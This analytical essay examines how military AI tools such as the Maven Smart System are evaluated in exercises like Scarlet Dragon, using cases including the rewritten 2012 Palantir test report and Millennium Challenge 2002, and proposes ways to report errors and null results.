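| Release | The command publishes a news story and files the report | The command restricts a report because it is embarrassing | The reviewer's reasons, and how the command treated favourable reports of similar sensitivity |

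Some cases fall between selection and suppression. A press officer who receives one good result and one bad one may write only about the good one. This is closer to selection if commanders and other units can still read both results, but suppression is more likely if the bad one also disappears from the internal files.

Selective publication alone can mislead readers. Suppose ten exercises test a tool that has no effect on how many errors reach the final orders, and the measured error rate varies by chance between exercises, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About five exercises will appear to show an improvement, averaging about 8 points. If each command publicises its exercise only when the result is good, readers will see about five successes and no failures.

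### Scarlet Dragon

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. St Clair (2025), in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, writes that the series began in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and now runs three times a year. Participants practise finding possible targets, narrowing them to lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to firing units and firing. They start with basic simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets.

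The most detailed public study is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), from Georgetown's CSET. It draws on interviews with current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors, held between June 2023 and February 2024. The research team also watched one interim development exercise, in June 2023, and used press reports, contract announcements and a commercial database of companies. Probasco kept the interviewees anonymous, which probably made them franker but makes it hard for readers to judge how large a stake each speaker had in the project.

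Probasco asked what it took to build Maven for Scarlet Dragon, and so wrote mostly about leadership, contracts and the companies' motives. Probasco starts from the software's success and states that details of its use were not appropriate to publish. The study is good evidence about how to develop military software quickly, but it was never meant to show how often soldiers accepted a wrong output.

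The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to its exercises. It set goals instead of fixed requirements, and sometimes gave the same task to more than one company to compare their approaches. At least 21 companies took part, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. Their engineers sat with soldiers, taught them the system and noted which features were useful or frustrating. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by targeting efficiency rather than software milestones.

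Probasco claims that about 20 people in the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell from the US invasion of Iraq. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. But Probasco doesn't define performance or say whether it includes accuracy. The comparison also leaves out the companies' engineers, who may have taken on some of the work.

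### What targeting efficiency leaves out

A cell can become more efficient by checking less. In an invented example, ten analysts review possible targets that software has flagged, and one flag in ten is wrong. The analysts never reject a correct flag.

| | Careful review | Quick review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per flag | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Decisions per hour | 100 | 600 |
| Wrong flags among them | 10 | 60 |
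| Wrong flags caught | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong flags approved | 2 | 48 |

A commander who measures decisions per hour will see a sixfold improvement. The cell is also approving 24 times as many wrong targets, but nobody has counted them, so the increase can go unreported without anyone hiding it. Counting the errors caught would also be misleading, because that number rises from 8 to 12, which looks like an improvement.

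Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that pace, each person in a cell of 20, deciding alone, would have 72 seconds per decision. The leaders evidently care about errors, but they can't know whether the decisions are high-quality without scoring them.

*Defense Command and Control* (2025), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes more figures from Corps officials. The officials said that a targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during a real operation, and that AI could raise this to 5,000. They also reported 62 software updates in ten months and a 600% improvement in "software efficiency". These figures all measure output, and they come from the organisation that ran the project.

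Scarlet Dragon's organisers should be able to calculate an error rate, because they know where the practice targets are. They could count how many wrong flags the software raised and how many of those people approved. MORSE, a company contracted to test the software continuously, may have counted the wrong flags the software raised, but Probasco gives none of its results.

There is some evidence that soldiers checked how well the AI was working. Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. In another case, soldiers saw performance fall as the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. These are two of the better public examples of people relying on AI appropriately, though they too leave out any problems that nobody noticed.

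### The case for building software this way

The corps had good reasons to work as it did. With an exercise every 90 days, a developer can learn within months that soldiers can't use the product and try again, instead of waiting years for a formal test. Soldiers using the software also discovered the problem of shifting weather, which is the kind of problem people seldom think of when they write requirements.

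The corps could also change direction because the project was judged by what it did for targeting rather than by whether it met a software schedule. The project began with a military intelligence brigade and moved to artillery when that looked more useful. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2022 that the team had managed its contracts successfully and asked mainly for better documentation.

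Sean Benson, a warrant officer in the corps, told St Clair that Scarlet Dragon is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". This informality helps because people are more willing to try an odd idea if failure won't go on anyone's record. But it also leaves outsiders without a list of what the corps tried, so they can't tell how many ideas failed.

Rapid development can be compatible with independent testing. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback, which is close to what the corps did. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

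GAO found that organisations running experiments like the corps's often gathered lessons but had not shared them widely. Corps officials said that the lack of formally documented guidelines made it hard for others to copy their approach. This looks like ordinary selection in what gets written up, because people busy with the next 90-day cycle have little reason to write for outsiders. GAO recommended a system for consolidating and sharing these lessons, which it still listed as open in July 2026.

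### The Palantir report of 2012

A sponsor can also pressure evaluators after they have written their report. In 2012 some Army units in Afghanistan wanted Palantir's software, which helped analysts find buried bombs. The Army had its own intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System, and officials at headquarters had resisted the units' requests.

In February 2012 General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Test and Evaluation Command to assess Palantir. Its testers surveyed soldiers in Afghanistan and issued a 50-page report on 25 April. They praised Palantir, criticised the Army's system as slow to process data, and recommended more Palantir servers in Afghanistan and formal training for intelligence officers. The Washington Times (2012) later obtained internal documents on what happened next.

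On 12 May Lynn Schnurr, the chief information officer of the Army's intelligence directorate, emailed a senior officer at the test command to complain about the recommendation on servers. The directorate backed the Army's own system. Many emails and calls followed, according to a November article in The Washington Times (2012). The next day the test command's executive officer wrote that he was rescinding the report and would send Schnurr the draft of a new one.

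The new version was dated 25 May. It no longer included the recommendations on servers and training, or a paragraph explaining that analysts could use Palantir to search several databases at once. A supervisor's comment that the Army's system was "overcomplicated" moved from the recommendations to a group of comments at the back. On 29 June Colonel Joseph Martin, who headed the Army Operational Test Command, signed a memo replacing the April report with the May one. A senior enlisted soldier in Afghanistan then signed an order to destroy every copy of the April report, and asked for the names of people who had received it.

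The newspaper reported the story in July, and Odierno had Lieutenant General William Grisoli investigate. In a memo that Inside Defense dates to 17 October, Grisoli reported that nobody in the intelligence directorate had intended to deceive Army decision-makers, and that its dealings with the test command had been professional and free of improper influence. Representative Duncan Hunter, a former Marine officer, rejected these findings and said the evidence in Grisoli's report showed "undue influence". A House committee opened a separate investigation.

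The Army's explanation is partly plausible. It told the makers of a television programme that it had withdrawn the April version so that the report "properly reflected the strengths and weaknesses of Palantir" and made recommendations that fitted the report's purpose (TheBlaze, *Questions submitted to the U.S. Army from 'For the Record'*, 2014). Odierno had asked for a judgement of performance, so advice on buying servers may well have gone beyond his request. The Army also worried about whether Palantir would work with its other systems. It signed a research agreement with the company on 30 May, which doesn't fit well with a plan to exclude it.

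The critics also have a strong case. The complaint came from the office that backed the competing system, and that office then got to see the new draft. The paragraph on searching databases described how the software performed, so it is hard to see why it fell outside the report's purpose. All the changes the newspaper described favoured the Army's system, although the reporters chose which ones to describe.

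Grisoli's finding concerned people's intentions and conduct, not whether the May version was more accurate. An investigator checking its accuracy would need to compare both versions of the report with the soldiers' original answers and a list of the alleged inaccuracies. The order to destroy the April version made that comparison harder. If the Army only wanted to avoid confusion, it could have marked the old copies "superseded".

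The April report was also limited because it was a field assessment in a war, based largely on what soldiers said about the software. Nobody assigned Palantir to units at random or had a full record of where the bombs were. The report was therefore good evidence of what users thought, but it could not show how many more bombs they found because of the software. Ten years later, the Pentagon's test office refused to approve the test plan for the Army's own system, which by then had Palantir as a supplier.

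### Rules that changed during play

Exercise control can change a result while the exercise is under way. A well-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, which involved about 13,500 people in live and simulated operations between 24 July and 15 August 2002. US Joint Forces Command used it to test new ideas, including "rapid decisive operations". Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper led the opposing force.

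*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the critique from Van Riper's side, went to a small number of readers that August. According to the critique, his forces struck the US fleet, and exercise control ruled that they had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship. Control reached that figure by working backwards from the minimum number of ships the US side needed to continue. The rules for night operations changed repeatedly within a few days, and under one version the US side could start a fight at night but the opposing force could not. From 29 July, exercise control gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. On 5 August, it had the defenders of two islands surrender so that the US side would have to attack only two others.

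The command had defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which almost any result would have satisfied.

General William Kernan, who ran the command, defended the event in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the opposing force could think freely, but within limits, because live troops and equipment were available only briefly. He also told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, so the sponsor did publish some unwelcome results.

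Restoring a sunken fleet is reasonable when thousands of people have come to train, but it would be a mistake to use what happens afterwards as evidence that the fleet's plan worked. Exercise control can avoid this by recording the first result before it resets the simulation. Likewise, if a staff loses a supply battalion because it accepted a wrong AI output, and control restores the battalion, the final state of the simulation won't show the loss the error caused.

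The two sides' accounts were also released unevenly. That winter, a military journal published *Millennium Challenge 2002: Setting the Mark* (Myers, 2002), a description of the event by an analyst at the command that ran it. Van Riper had complained to the *Army Times*, but the detailed critique stayed secret. A researcher asked for it in 2013 and received part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it (National Security Archive, *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare*, 2024). For two decades, the public could read the command's account in much more detail than its opponent's, though the delay does not prove suppression, because declassification is often slow.

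### A news story from V Corps

Most people who hear about AI in an exercise hear about it from a public-affairs office. Blanco, a soldier writing for V Corps, described the results of using Maven in Warfighter Exercise 26-03 as "immediate and tangible". The corps's current operations sergeant major likewise described benefits to the speed and quality of decisions. Blanco's story gives no figures, and an independent evaluator would need much more information to test its claims.

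| Claim in the story | What an evaluator would need |
| --- | --- |
| Maven shortened the decision-making cycle | Start and end times for the same kinds of decision with and without it |
| Commanders had a clearer picture of the battlefield | Their picture compared with the simulation's record |
| Maven picked out enemy vehicles in video | Counts of right, wrong and missed vehicles, and of the wrong flags that analysts accepted |
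| It helped commanders make informed and precise decisions | Judges who scored the decisions without knowing which ones involved Maven |

Blanco wrote a public-affairs story to tell soldiers, families and taxpayers what the unit was doing, not to evaluate the software, though the story includes an officer's warning about poor outputs. Readers can reasonably conclude from it that V Corps used Maven and that its leaders liked it. The differing accounts of the Air Force's DASH-2 sprint show how much a second speaker can add, even when the first account is accurate.

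Public-affairs stories can also give a researcher leads. Blanco mentions that the corps had built a tool to track AI projects across its units, including the 2nd Cavalry Regiment. An evaluator could ask for a list of the tracked projects before an exercise to find out which software to look for.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in combat or testing. The office reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. It evaluates weapons and software and doesn't usually study how staffs behave, but it can tell a programme that it won't be able to answer the question with its measures, as it did with the Army's 2022 plan.

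In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support, although it could ask for some back after 60 days. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the cuts by saying that many of the office's functions were redundant or not required by law, and that he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

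Sources differ on the size of the cut. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites the same audit for a fall from 126 posts to 30. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff before the cut, some of them military. On any of these counts, the office initially lost most of its civilian posts, though it had regained some by January 2026.

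The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO heard that some of the drop came from programmes ending or merging, while the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

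GAO concluded that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without expertise in some areas. Staff also told GAO they had lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. DOT&E's acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. Both accounts could be true, since the office can do sound work on the programmes it still has the people to examine.

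On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the address could still open many of the files on the website on 17 August, and archived copies. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a Pentagon official had said that adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. Warren and Norcross replied that the reports were unclassified and that the law requires an unrestricted version.

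The security argument has some merit, because harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. It is weaker for reports that anyone could download for years, since an adversary probably has them already. The public evidence doesn't show whether officials meant to avoid embarrassment. The analysis behind the decision, which Warren and Norcross requested, would help answer that. Whatever the motive, reports like the one on the Army's 2022 test plan are now harder for the public to find.

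### Plans, observers and null results

Sponsors could fix their measures before an exercise by filing a page that states the question, the measures, the planned number of cases and the result that would count against the tool. The definition of success for Millennium Challenge would not have met the last requirement. If a measure had to change during play, someone would record when and why it changed.

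A controlled test fits badly with an event like Scarlet Dragon, where people change the software and the goals as they learn. The corps could leave most of each event open to such changes and reserve the last afternoon for a test. Developers would freeze the software, exercise control would plant a set number of wrong flags, and someone would count how many the cell approved. With three events a year, the corps would soon have a useful series of results, though each test would take up a few hours of expensive exercise time.

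A sponsor that commits to a measure can still choose a poor one. It could measure speed honestly, for example, and learn nothing about errors. At least one measure should therefore be able to show the tool's failings, and the obvious choice is the number of wrong outputs that people accepted.

Independent observers would help with the choice of measures as well as the counting. But an evaluator who needs an invitation to the next exercise has a reason to soften the report on the current one. A separate budget, a contract covering several exercises and a right to publish after security review would reduce that pressure. Observers also need staff and access to data, as the test office's experience shows, and formal independence doesn't provide either.

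Requiring sponsors to report null results, meaning comparisons that find no clear difference, would address selection most directly. If sponsors had to publish a result for every comparison they had filed, readers would see all ten of the invented exercises, and the average would be close to zero. Sponsors would also have to report comparisons that failed, for example because the logging software broke.

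Small exercises will produce many findings of "no clear difference" between two teams even when a tool works. Such a finding is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm, so sponsors should publish the range of effects that the data allow. Sponsors might respond to a duty to report results by filing fewer comparisons. A public list of large exercises would show where sponsors had filed nothing. For secret exercises, a body with security clearance could hold the results and publish only whether the sponsor had submitted them.

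The filing requirement is probably the best place to start, because it costs little and lets outsiders notice when a result is missing. It would not have preserved the April 2012 report on Palantir, which was finished and distributed. An office outside the Army would have had to keep a copy. DOT&E would be a natural choice, though it would need more staff.
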